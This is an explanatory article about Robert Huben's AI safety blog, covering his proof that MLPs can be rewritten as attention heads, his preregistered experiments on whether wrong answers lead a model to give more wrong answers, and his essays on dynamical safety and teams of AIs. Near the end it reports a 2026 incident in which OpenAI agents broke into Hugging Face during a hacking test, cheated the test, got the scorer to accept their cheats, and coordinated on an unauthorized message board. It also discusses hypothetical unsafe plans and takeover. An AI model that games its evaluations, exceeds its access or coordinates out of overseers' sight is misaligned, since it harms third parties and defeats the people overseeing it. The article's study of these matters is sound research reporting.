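# Robert Huben's blog "From AI to ZI": experiments on language models, interpretability research and views on AI safety

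## The blog and its first mathematical result about transformers

Robert Huben started "From AI to ZI", a blog about artificial intelligence and its safety, on the newsletter platform Substack in November 2022. He also posts as Robert_AIZI on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much AI safety research first appears informally. He generally published his technical posts in both places, and LessWrong's readers raised the more probing objections. LessWrong also has a few pieces that the Substack archive lacks, including an explanation of a trick from functional analysis.

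Five posts appeared between 25 May and 14 July 2023, then none until 1 November, when Huben looked back on the blog's first twelve months. In a short December post, Huben explained the irregular schedule. Four more posts followed in the first half of 2024. In the last one in the Substack archive, dated 3 June 2024, Huben comments on a report by the AI company Anthropic about sparse autoencoders, small networks that pick out interpretable features in a larger model. One later piece on the same technique appeared only on LessWrong.

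Huben mentions personal background only in passing. A January 2023 post gives its target audience as "Me from a week ago", which fairly describes how Huben was learning the subject in public. In the research reports, Huben warns that statistics is not a strong point. The 2023 paper discussed below acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

Many posts open with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident to be in which claims. In one post, Huben labels each conclusion separately, from "high confidence" down to "joke". In spring 2023, Huben ran an experiment on whether wrong answers lead a language model to give more wrong answers. Huben preregistered it by publishing the hypotheses, prompts and planned statistical tests before collecting any data. In the write-up, *Research Report*, Huben marked the sections unchanged from the plan and flagged the one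 test added afterwards. Huben did not repeat the experiment on the newer GPT-4, which would have meant changing one line of code and spending about $50, because the plan did not include it. The code and the model's responses are public. After a bug was found to have distorted the data, Huben added a notice to the top of the original report and published a corrected *Research Report* with significantly different results.

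Preregistration is particularly useful in experiments of this kind. Asking a model the same question under a hundred different prompts costs very little, and an experimenter who tries enough prompts will probably find one that gives the hoped-for result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes such experiments as a rapidly growing paradigm with advantages in scale, cost and experimental control.

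### What happens inside a transformer

Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the span of tokens a model can process at once, up to 2,048 in GPT-3. The model uses the tokens in this window to compute a probability for every possible next token. One token is chosen and added to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

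GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017 and used in current language models. A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream and has 12,288 entries in GPT-3. Two kinds of sublayer alternate, each reading from the residual stream and adding to it.

An attention head moves information between positions, so a word late in a sentence can pick up information from an earlier one. For each position, the head computes a score for every position it may draw information from. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The head then uses the weights to average the information from those positions and adds the result to the residual stream.

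The other sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network), works on each position separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a fixed function called the activation function, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the result, to the residual stream.

Training, rather than an engineer, determines the rules that such a network follows by setting billions of numerical parameters. Safety researchers can test a model's outputs, but only on inputs that somebody thought of, and a model that behaved well for the wrong reasons would pass. This is the main motive for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's internal computations in terms that people can follow. Much of that work looks for features, which are directions in the internal vectors that represent some property of the input, such as the text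 being in French.

### From counting parameters to a construction

Huben came to the mathematics by working out how GPT-3's parameters are distributed, in *How does GPT-3 spend its 175B parameters*, posted in January 2023. If D is the width of the residual stream, the attention heads in one layer have about 4D² parameters in total. The layer's MLP has 4D hidden neurons, each with D input weights and D output weights, which makes 8D². With D = 12,288 and 96 layers, this gives roughly 58 billion parameters for attention and 116 billion for the MLPs. Everything else accounts for less than 1% of the total.

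The totals matched OpenAI's published figures to within about 1% for every size of GPT-3 except GPT-3 XL, where Huben suspected a typo in OpenAI's table. A commenter who had done the calculation independently suspected the same. Another commenter corrected Huben's statement that layer normalization, a rescaling step between sublayers, has no parameters.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, was one of the most influential interpretability analyses of the time, and it made progress by studying small transformers without MLPs. Huben admired the work but pointed out that it left out two-thirds of a model like GPT-3. He thought the gap was perhaps even larger, because attention and MLP sublayers mix information in different ways and probably produce more complexity together than either does alone. Elhage and colleagues had also written that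 a fuller understanding would need progress on MLPs. Huben's next idea was to avoid the problem by rewriting the MLPs as attention heads.

The core of the construction fits in a few lines. Suppose a neuron reads the number x from the vector at its position, and suppose its activation function is SiLU, which equals x·σ(x). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Now take an attention head that may look at only two places, its own position with score x and a dummy position with score 0. Softmax gives the head's own position the weight e^x/(e^x + 1), and dividing top and bottom by e^x turns this into σ(x). If the head's own position carries the value x and the dummy carries 0, the weighted average is

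σ(x)·x + σ(−x)·0 = x·σ(x) = SiLU(x).

For x = 2, e² is about 7.39, so the weight is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and the output is about 1.76. For x = −2, the weight falls to 0.12 and the output is about −0.24. Like the neuron, the head leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero.

Huben's first post on the construction replaced each MLP with three attention layers. In the first layer, each position attended only to itself, which reduces attention to matrix multiplication, and the result was stored in extra coordinates of the residual stream. The second layer applied SiLU to those coordinates, using one attention head per coordinate. The third multiplied by the MLP's output weights and cleared the extra coordinates for reuse. The extra coordinates made the residual stream about five times as wide.

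In an addendum, Huben reduced the three layers to one, having noticed that a neuron and an attention head both read linearly from the residual stream, apply one nonlinear step, and write back linearly. A single head can therefore read, apply the SiLU and write without storing anything in between. For GPT-3, the width would now rise by 17%, from 12,288 to 14,337.

### The theorem and its conditions

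In September 2023, Huben and Morris (2023) formally proved the equivalence in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*. Valerie Morris had also helped to edit the blog. Their proof adds one "bias token" to the context and one coordinate to the residual stream, equal to 1 at the bias token and 0 everywhere else. A mask, which is a table of which positions may attend to which others, restricts each position to itself and the bias token.

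If v is a neuron's reading weights and w its writing weights, then x is the product of the position's vector with v. Huben and Morris set the head's scores to 0 for its own position and −x for the bias token. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the weights are the same as in the example above. They set the head's value matrix to the product of v and w, so the position's value is x·w. The head then outputs SiLU(x)·w, exactly what the neuron would have added. An MLP with ℓ neurons equals the sum of ℓ such heads, each with internal dimension 1, meaning it handles a single number at a time. The original attention heads need only a small adjustment to ignore the bias token.

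The theorem holds for activation functions of the form a₁·SiLU(a₂x), where a₁ and a₂ are constants. Other common functions can be approximated. ReLU returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and SiLU(kx)/k approaches it as k grows, with an error of at most 0.2785/k. GeLU, the function in GPT-3, is close to SiLU(1.702x)/1.702, but the gap of up to 0.0203 does not shrink, so a GPT-3 converted this way would have a small fixed error at its neurons. Huben and Morris write in their discussion that any transformer can be made attention-only, which is somewhat more than they proved.

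The conversion also requires each sublayer to add its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it, because the new heads output 0 in the extra coordinate and would otherwise erase the bias token's 1 after one step. The proof also assumes that layer normalization leaves the added coordinate unchanged. Ordinary layer normalization averages over all coordinates, so a working conversion would have to exempt the new one. This is easy to do, but it changes the architecture.

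The mask might also seem artificial, since language models normally let each position attend to all earlier ones. Huben and Morris respond by proving that the weights can imitate any stricter mask, to within an arbitrarily small error, by adding a very large number to the permitted scores. For GPT-2, they calculate that about 1.6 billion would be enough. They acknowledge that such weights would work poorly with common training methods, which penalize large weights or switch off entries at random. Rounding is also a problem. In the single-precision format they use to set their error target, numbers near 1.6 billion are spaced 128 apart, so a difference of 2 between two scores would be lost. Subtracting the large number from the forbidden scores instead would avoid this.

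Huben's demonstration code tests the pieces on small random matrices, where the largest discrepancies are around 10⁻¹³. It does not test how errors build up over many layers, and the paper reports no conversion of a trained model.

### What the conversion was for, and what it costs

Huben hoped to reduce the task of interpreting attention and MLPs to interpreting attention alone. If researchers had tools that worked on attention heads, they could convert a model to use only attention and apply the tools to all of it. Huben expected attention-only models to be slower and less capable than ordinary ones, and counted that as an advantage because the aim was safety.

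A commenter on LessWrong called the construction cute and asked whether it really needed one head per neuron. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-3's predecessor, that would increase the number of heads in each layer from 12 to about 3,000, which the commenter thought was too many for the method to be useful on real models. Huben confirmed the count. GPT-3 would need 49,152 new heads in each layer, in addition to its original 96. When a second commenter asked whether a tighter construction was possible, Huben conceded that the efficiency was at the level of "interesting trivia" and saw no obvious way to improve it, because the argument depends on giving each neuron its own head. The method might still supplement Anthropic's techniques, which worked on heads but not on MLPs.

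In the addendum, Huben suggested as a "hot take", with much less stated confidence than the rest, that MLPs may be hard to interpret simply because each one amounts to some 500 times as many heads as an attention sublayer. One testable consequence is that tools that can handle an attention-only transformer with 10,000 heads should do about equally well on an ordinary transformer with 20 heads plus MLPs. Huben summed this up in the slogan "scale is all you need", which he marked as a joke. By September, Huben and Morris were presenting the slogan without that label, as something that may be true of interpretability.

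The figure of 500 depends heavily on what is counted, though. The ratio is two to one by parameters, as the paper notes. It is four to one if one counts internal dimensions instead of heads, since an ordinary GPT-3 head has 128 and a converted neuron has 1. Existing tools may also reveal little about the converted neurons. Much of what makes an ordinary head legible is its attention pattern, which shows which words draw on which others. A converted neuron draws on no other word, so its pattern is a single number, σ(x), which anyone who could read the neuron's input x in the original MLP already had. The conversion puts the MLP into the same notation as attention, which may be useful for theory, but researchers would still have to find out what 49,152 neurons respond to.

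A commenter pointed Huben to a similar 2019 architecture by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, which drops the MLPs and lets attention heads also attend to fixed, learned vectors. Huben replied that they had trained a new kind of model, whereas the construction converts an existing one with almost no change in its output. The paper acknowledges the similarity and notes that a single such vector, shared by all heads, could serve as the bias token.

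Huben and Morris presented the result at Mathematics of Modern Machine Learning, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference. They left open whether an attention-only transformer trained from scratch could compete with the usual design in speed. The conversion does not seem to have become a working interpretability tool, and by June 2023 Huben's own research had turned to sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features in a model's activations without rebuilding the model. The second LessWrong commenter had suggested approaching the exchange empirically, by training each kind of sublayer to imitate the other. In work published in 2024, researchers tried one half of this on a translation model. They trained shallow feedforward networks to replace attention and got comparable performance, but the networks needed more parameters and could only handle text up to a fixed length.

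## Spring 2023: do wrong answers lead a model to give more wrong answers?

Huben's preregistered experiment of spring 2023 was part of a series in which he studied only what language models write, not their internal workings. The series concerned a worry discussed on LessWrong at the time, that a chatbot that misbehaves once may keep misbehaving.

A chatbot's context includes its own earlier replies, so a wrong answer becomes part of the input for the next one. Burns, Ye and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that models learn to imitate text whether or not it is true. False text should therefore make further false text more likely, although most of the models they tested were robust to this. Huben calls the general pattern a "behavioral cascade". A behavior in the model's context makes the same behavior more likely in its output, the output joins the context, and eventually the model is locked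 into that behavior. Huben studied the version with factual errors, an "incorrectness cascade", because errors are easy to count.

### Simulator theory and the Waluigi effect

Huben based his expectations on simulator theory, which goes back to the LessWrong writer Janus. As Huben paraphrases it in *Early Results*, a language model assigns probabilities to the processes that might have produced its context, such as Stephen King writing a novel, Barack Obama giving a speech, or a program printing an error message. Each further stretch of text is Bayesian evidence that raises the probability of the processes likely to have produced it and lowers that of the rest. The model then continues the text as the most probable process would.

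Nardo (2023) argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite, and that the opposite wins in the end. The name comes from Luigi, a Nintendo character, and his villainous counterpart Waluigi. Suppose the context could come from an honest Luigi or a deceptive Waluigi. Good behavior does not rule out Waluigi, who may be pretending, but one bad act permanently rules out Luigi, who never misbehaves. "A single line of dialogue" would then be enough to make a chatbot collapse into a Waluigi.

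To show that a cascade is mathematically possible, Huben simplified an example from Nardo's *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, which treats GPT as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. In his version, a model reads one token and writes one token, either T for typical text or U for unusual text. It writes U 1% of the time after a T and always after a U. The chance that the text is still typical after 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and after 500 steps it is below 1%. Changing the 1% to any other positive probability would only change how quickly the text becomes unusual.

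The result would be different if the model could recover. Let r be the chance that a U leads back to a T. In the long run, the model then spends a share 0.01/(0.01 + r) of its time in the unusual state. That share is 91% if r is 0.1%, 50% if r is 1%, and 9% if r is 10%. Huben states in a footnote to the example that unusual behavior must never return to typical behavior. As a commenter on Nardo's *Remarks* noted, real language models give every token some positive probability, so no state is strictly inescapable.

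Commenters on the Waluigi post found another gap in its argument. Suppose Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. Every A doubles the odds in favor of Luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a B levels off at 50%. A reply defended part of the argument by pointing to the limited context window. A model that can see only the last ten tokens can never assign Waluigi a probability below 1 in 1,025, so if the change caused by a single B is irreversible, it will eventually happen. Nardo accepted that the collapse was not inevitable, and added that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as by repeating one word forever.

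### A pilot with false sums

Huben's first test used arithmetic. He gave GPT-4 a list of false sums followed by an unfinished one, such as "1+3=7. 8+2=5. 5+6=", and counted how often it finished the last sum wrongly. The list held between 0 and 1,024 false sums, and Huben ran each length 100 times. Wrong completions became more frequent up to 32 false sums, less frequent from there to 128, and more frequent again up to 1,024. They never exceeded 38 in 100. (The abstract of *Early Results* puts the first peak at 128, but Huben's own description of the curve implies 32.)

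Huben called this mixed evidence for simulator theory. After 32 falsehoods in a row, a model that infers the process behind its context should be nearly certain that another will follow, and additional falsehoods should not make it less certain.

However, the ceiling of 38 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huben sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the model's probabilities and rescales them, favoring the likeliest answer. Suppose GPT-4 gave the true sum a probability of 30% and spread the other 70% evenly over the sixteen remaining sums that two digits can make. At a temperature of 0.5, it would answer wrongly only about a quarter of the time. The false sums were also all in the user's message, so GPT-4 had not made any of the errors itself. In ten of the runs with one to four false sums, it started to comment on the list instead of finishing it, for example by writing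 that the sequence did not follow.

### The preregistered study

On 7 April 2023 Huben posted the plan for a larger study of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a chat version of GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 1. The questions were very easy and offered two answers, such as whether apples are red or blue. GPT-4 had drafted them, and Huben removed or edited those that were ambiguous or that the model failed in early tests, so a wrong answer was unlikely to come from ignorance.

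In each run, the model received 0 to 10 earlier questions with the wrong answers already filled in, and then a new question. For each of ten instructions, Huben did 100 runs with each number of earlier questions from 1 to 10, and asked all 65 questions once with no earlier questions, for a total of 10,650 responses.

One of the ten instructions was blank. Three others told the model that it always answers correctly, that it always answers incorrectly, or that it gives helpful, honest and harmless answers. Another told it to stay consistent with its previous answers, so if it had given a wrong answer, all later ones should be wrong too. A sixth told it to choose at the start between being a Luigi, who is always right, and a Waluigi, who is always wrong. The last four described an AI with an IQ of 100, 150, 200 or 1,000.

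Huben mainly hypothesized that a model would give wrong answers more often if the context already contained wrong answers. He used the IQ instructions to test a second hypothesis, that flattery would strengthen this effect. This came from Nardo's remark that a model will treat a prompt as unreliable if it praises the character it describes absurdly, for instance by giving her an IQ of 9000.

The first *Research Report* found hardly any effect. Apart from the instruction to answer incorrectly, the error rate never passed 14% under any condition. The largest increases, under the consistency and Luigi-Waluigi instructions, came to 8 or 9 percentage points over ten wrong answers. Huben concluded that the effect was too small for a cascade and that one line of dialogue was clearly not enough. He suggested an alternative, in which correct answering is a stable equilibrium that the model returns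 to after a slip, as a ball returns to the bottom of a bowl. (A later essay on unsafe AI as a dynamical system develops this way of thinking.)

Huben was not entirely comfortable with the result. He thought a person who had seen ten wrong answers and been told to be consistent would surely pick up the pattern, and he could not explain why the model did not. He listed the low error rates as a limitation and wrote that he had perhaps used the model in a way that failed to bring out its abilities.

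### The bug and the corrected result

That turned out to be right. In OpenAI's chat interface, every message has a role label: "system" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. Huben's code had labelled the earlier wrong answers "system", so they appeared between the user's questions as messages from the operator rather than as the model's own answers. The preregistered plan had specified the "assistant" label, so the corrected run was the first to follow it.

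Fixing the label changed the results greatly. Under the consistency and Luigi-Waluigi instructions, the error rate rose from about zero to more than 90% by the fourth wrong answer. Under seven other instructions, it stayed close to zero for the first two wrong answers, then rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional one, reaching between 60 and 70% after ten. Under the instruction to answer incorrectly, it was above 95% throughout, which left little room for an increase. Replies in the wrong format also fell from 333 to 12.

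Neither version of the data supported the second hypothesis. In the corrected data, the rise in errors did not differ significantly between the four IQ levels. The bugged data had shown one significant difference, which contradicted the hypothesis.

Huben took the episode as support for his earlier point that how one invokes a model strongly affects what it does. The same words had produced an error rate of at most 14% under one label and over 60% under another. Later work confirms that the label matters, though not always in the same direction. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on controversial claims. They showed each model a view opposed to the one it usually gave. The models switched sides in 28% of responses when the view appeared as their own earlier reply, and in 18% when it came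 from the user. On coding problems, a user's wrong suggestion had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 45%, compared with 36% for mistakes presented as the model's own.

### How far the result supports simulator theory

Huben announced the correction with a headline saying simulator theory was real. The bugged data had made him think the theory was nearly refuted, because the model seemed unable to simulate even someone who was plainly giving wrong answers. In the corrected data, the model did simulate such a person.

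One commenter found the data unsurprising but called the headline an overclaim. Another, who wrote as the theory's originator, replied that at this level the theory makes the same predictions as the usual machine-learning account. If so, the experiment could not have provided evidence for one over the other. However they do it, language models are good at picking up patterns from examples in their context, such as a run of wrong answers. Huben agreed that he had overclaimed in the headline. He had meant it to convey how far and in which direction he had changed his mind, and he accepted that several other explanations fitted the data. He said he would run experiments to distinguish between them.

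A commenter also suggested repeating the test on code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 family. Simulator theory applies most directly to a base model, which is trained only to predict text, whereas OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo further to be a helpful assistant. Training for helpfulness ought to make a model less inclined to copy mistakes, though, so it is rather striking that the effect appeared at all.

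The corrected data give little support to the Waluigi argument. Under the seven ordinary instructions, it took about three wrong answers to push the error rate past 10% and seven more to bring it to 60 or 70%. Each wrong answer multiplied the odds of another by roughly 1.5. The argument requires a much larger factor, because an honest character would almost never say that apples are blue, so one such answer should make it almost certain that the character isn't honest. The two instructions that did produce a sudden jump both told the model to match its earlier answers, in one case explicitly, so a model that kept giving wrong answers may have been following instructions. Huben made a similar point, that the model behaved as if it had combined the instruction with its record and concluded that it should answer incorrectly.

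Huben also did not observe a cascade. Every history in the study contained only wrong answers, and each run stopped after the model gave one answer. After ten errors under an ordinary instruction, the model still answered correctly 30 to 40% of the time. In a real conversation, those correct answers would enter the context and might lead the model back to answering correctly. Huben hoped to run a longer chain that kept the model's own answers in the conversation, but no such run appears on the blog.

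### Later experiments on models and their own mistakes

The basic effect has held up well on newer models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then changed a chosen share of the earlier totals to wrong ones. The larger that share, the worse the models did at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They also ran the task with an error-free history, a control Huben's study lacked, to separate the effect of errors from that of a long conversation. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect over 100 turns with an error-free history but still got worse when the history contained errors.

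A commenter on Huben's correction said the data supported the AI researcher Yann LeCun better than simulator theory, and this work also bears on that claim. LeCun had argued that models which write one token at a time are doomed because errors accumulate. As in the two-token example, if each step succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, t steps succeed with probability p^t. Sinha and colleagues start from the same formula and find that p falls as errors accumulate. But they also point out that a small gain in p lets a model complete many more steps. A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error at 99% per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

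Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer did much better. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, and their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to succeed at a task instead of continuing a text in the most likely way, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns weakened the influence of those turns.

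Reasoning protects a model less when it has to look at the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one incorrect solution lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%, but lowered GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

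In these tests, though, the wrong answer belongs to the same problem the model has to solve, so the model can copy it. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller open models hard science questions, each with one wrong answer already repeated ten times. When the models chose wrongly, they chose that answer in 75 to 99% of cases. Such copying cannot explain Huben's result, because his histories consisted of other questions. His model picked up something closer to a general tendency to choose the wrong option.

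A commenter on the Waluigi post had predicted that training could remove most of the problem if the training text showed assistants that slip and then correct themselves. Nam and colleagues tried something similar by adding made-up mistakes to the context during reinforcement learning. Accuracy after earlier assistant errors was 43% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains did not reliably carry over when a model had to improve on its own mistakes over repeated attempts.

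Several groups have since studied chains in which a model's own output feeds back into its context. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly had GPT-OSS-20B refine its own last solution, and its accuracy gradually declined, whereas taking a majority vote over independent attempts improved it. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question and then challenged the answer nine times with a phrase such as "Think again". They modelled the sequence as a two-state Markov chain with recovery, which has the same mathematics as the two-token example with a positive r. On mathematics questions, they predicted that accuracy would not collapse but would settle below its first-turn level, by an average of 12 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-nano. However, the pressure came from the user, and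 when the researchers repeated the question without the challenge, accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

Models can also recover in the middle of an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in the other 28%.

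The closest match to the cascade Huben had in mind is probably a model writing a long factual text with nobody intervening. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked such texts claim by claim. A false claim made the next claim more likely to be false, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The difference between the two models is partly arithmetic, because the smallest already made a false claim 74% of the time after a true one, so its rate could not have risen by more than about a third. The larger model's rate rose from 29% after a true claim to only about 50% after a false one.

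## Essays and forecasts on AI safety, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, Huben turned from cascades of wrong answers to unsafe behavior in general. He proposed treating an unsafe AI as a dynamical system, which moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule.

### Whether small faults die out or grow

Safety researchers often study a single pass, in which a model reads a text and predicts one token. In use, the model runs repeatedly on its own output. Huben writes F for the function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over sequences one token longer. Researchers who study a single pass are studying F, and in the dynamical approach they study the result of applying F k times in a row.

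Whether an AI's refusals are independent of one another matters most for long plans. Huben imagines an AI that writes a 100-step plan for world domination but, because it prefers to behave ethically, carries out each step only 1% of the time. If its refusals were independent, the chance of completing the plan would be 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200. Huben calls this prediction "horribly naive" because the first unsafe step might put the model into an "unsafe mode" in which it performs every later step. The chance would then be 1%.

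Between these extremes, nearly everything depends on how long the unsafe mode lasts. Suppose the model takes the first step 1% of the time and each later step with probability s. It completes the plan with probability 0.01·s^99, which is about 0.4% if s is 99%, 1 in 16,000 if s is 95%, and less than 1 in 100 billion if s is 80%. For long plans, a model that slips often but soon recovers is therefore much safer than one that rarely slips and never recovers. (This assumes that one refusal ends the plan.)

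Huben's proposed research agenda starts by dividing all possible token sequences into safe and unsafe regions. A sequence is unsafe if it is likely to lead to behavior such as deceiving people or seizing power. Researchers would then check whether sequences in either region tend to move into the other, and whether a model that enters the unsafe region tends to stay there. They would also look for text that makes a safe model unsafe, which is an attack, and for text with the opposite effect, which could be used to correct a deployed system. A safer model would tend to stay in the safe region and to leave the unsafe one.

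Huben gives no equation for stability, but a simple textbook case illustrates it. If each step multiplies a small fault by 0.9, half a percent of it is left after 50 steps. If each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 117-fold. Simulator theory suggests growth in both directions, so a model could fall into a vicious or a virtuous cycle, depending on how it starts. Huben's corrected cascade result shows this self-reinforcement, but not that a model stays in the unsafe region once it gets there.

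Huben's definition of the agenda's regions does not say how far ahead "likely to lead to" extends. If it covers only the next sentence, a model may cross the boundary constantly. If it covers the next thousand sentences, a polite conversation that will eventually go wrong already counts as unsafe, which makes the unsafe region stable partly by definition. An experimenter would have to choose the time span first.

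### Misbehavior without an attacker

Two months earlier, Huben had been fairly optimistic, suggesting in *Is behavioral safety “solved” in non-adversarial conditions?* that two training methods were enough to make language models behave well in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to make them behave unsafely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the model to give answers that this network scores highly. Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, replaces much of the human feedback with judgments by an AI that applies a written list of principles.

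Huben defined the terms in the title narrowly. A model is "behaviorally safe" if it doesn't do obviously bad things such as lying, stealing, breaking the law or promoting hate, a description he adapted from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Conditions are "non-adversarial" when a typical user tries in good faith to use the AI in an approved way and follows simple rules. This excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model reads. "Solved" means failures are vanishingly rare or easy to patch.

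Huben answered yes, going by "gut and vibes". The one notable exception he knew of was Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, which behaved aggressively toward users in February 2023. He accepted a popular explanation that Microsoft had not given it enough RLHF. Every later case he had heard of involved adversarial prompts, and he took the lack of other cases as evidence that there were none.

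That inference can support only a modest claim, because even if someone sees 1,000 ordinary conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. In a service with ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures daily. One commenter objected that nobody had seen enough cases to know how common failures were, and asked what threshold would count as solved, given that harms differ in size as well as frequency.

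Another commenter changed Huben's mind by pointing to hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. The commenter argued that developers had meant RLHF to make models truthful, so a model that often gives false answers does not work as intended. Huben replied that he would trust a current model to be friendly to his grandmother but would worry about what she "learned" from it. He had missed the problem because he already knew not to use the models where accuracy was critical. He added a note to the post changing his answer to no, and wrote that hallucinations, whether or not they are lies, burden users too much for the models to count as behaviorally safe.

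A third commenter thought Huben had conceded too much, because lying requires knowing the truth and the commenter knew of no evidence that GPT-4 held back things it knew. The commenter thought a better argument against RLHF was its effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-4 was well calibrated before RLHF and less so afterwards, so the training had damaged something useful. The commenter who had raised hallucinations replied that raters who cannot check every fact will sometimes reward a believable falsehood, and that this may teach the model to give such answers.

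Since then, AI agents have also misbehaved more seriously without an attacker prompting them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language summary, reports that two employees of the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Cotra was one of the three. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats.

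This undercuts Huben's assumption that serious misbehavior comes from adversarial prompts, but it does not directly refute his original yes, because a company testing its agents' hacking skills is not a typical user. METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without a failure rate, that count can't be used to test the claim that failures happen "vanishingly rarely". METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what motives drove the worst ones and how training produced those motives. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong copy of METR's report, criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms of access and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

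Huben had never taken good behavior in ordinary use as proof of deeper safety. Even while his answer was yes, he called such behavior a critical milestone but left open how hard it would be to get from there to a model that is not secretly seeking power. Looking inside the model might help with that, but Huben later doubted that current tools would find the features that matter.

### Teams of AIs

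In another July 2023 essay, Huben argued that teams of AIs will probably be more superintelligent than individual AIs. Winning a war or building a nuclear bomb takes many people working together. Even if 100 people are only ten times as powerful as one, the most powerful agents in a society are still teams. He expected the same of AIs, however intelligent each one is, and counted several copies of one AI as a team.

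He considered the objection that an AI might always gain more from using its computing power to improve its own intelligence than from running partners. He replied that running a model costs far less than training one. By his estimate, one copy of GPT-4 writing nonstop for a year would cost about $4,500, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of training it at $100 million. An AI could therefore run 200 copies of itself for a year for less than 1% of the cost of training a successor. He also argued that a team can make many good decisions in the time a single AI needs to make a few excellent ones.

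The estimated running cost looks about ten times too low. At the 12 tokens per second that Huben measured, a copy writes about 378 million tokens a year. OpenAI then charged 12 cents per thousand output tokens for GPT-4 with its largest context window, so a year's output would cost about $45,000. One percent of $100 million would pay for 22 copies instead of 200, which is still a team. But the argument shows only that an AI would want some helpers, not whether the result would be a group of equals or one dominant system with assistants.

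*Are corporations superintelligent?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes limits to what corporations can achieve by adding people. Corporations do well at tasks that divide into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. Huben's claim that a team is more capable than one of its members still holds, but a team may lose to a single AI that thinks better or faster.

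The gain from adding members also depends on how different they are. If eleven advisers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 75% of the time. If they are identical copies that all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 60% of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because each answer is partly random. Cheng and colleagues found that majority voting improved a model's accuracy, so even a team of copies can gain something.

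AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives reasons to be careful with the analogy. For instance, fences can control the spread of people more reliably than that of software, and designers can't split a person into separate mental modules.

Huben did not think that teams of AIs would make an AI takeover much less likely. Teams might prevent a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency. The AIs would instead form something like corporations or governments, with management overhead, conflicts of interest and occasional mutinies. But a team of copies that agree on everything is hard to tell apart from a singleton.

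The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can organize themselves on a large scale. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and UNDEF reports that 700 of them took part in the attack. This does not show that they achieved more than a single agent with the same computing power would have. At least one agent refused to join because it judged the activity malicious.

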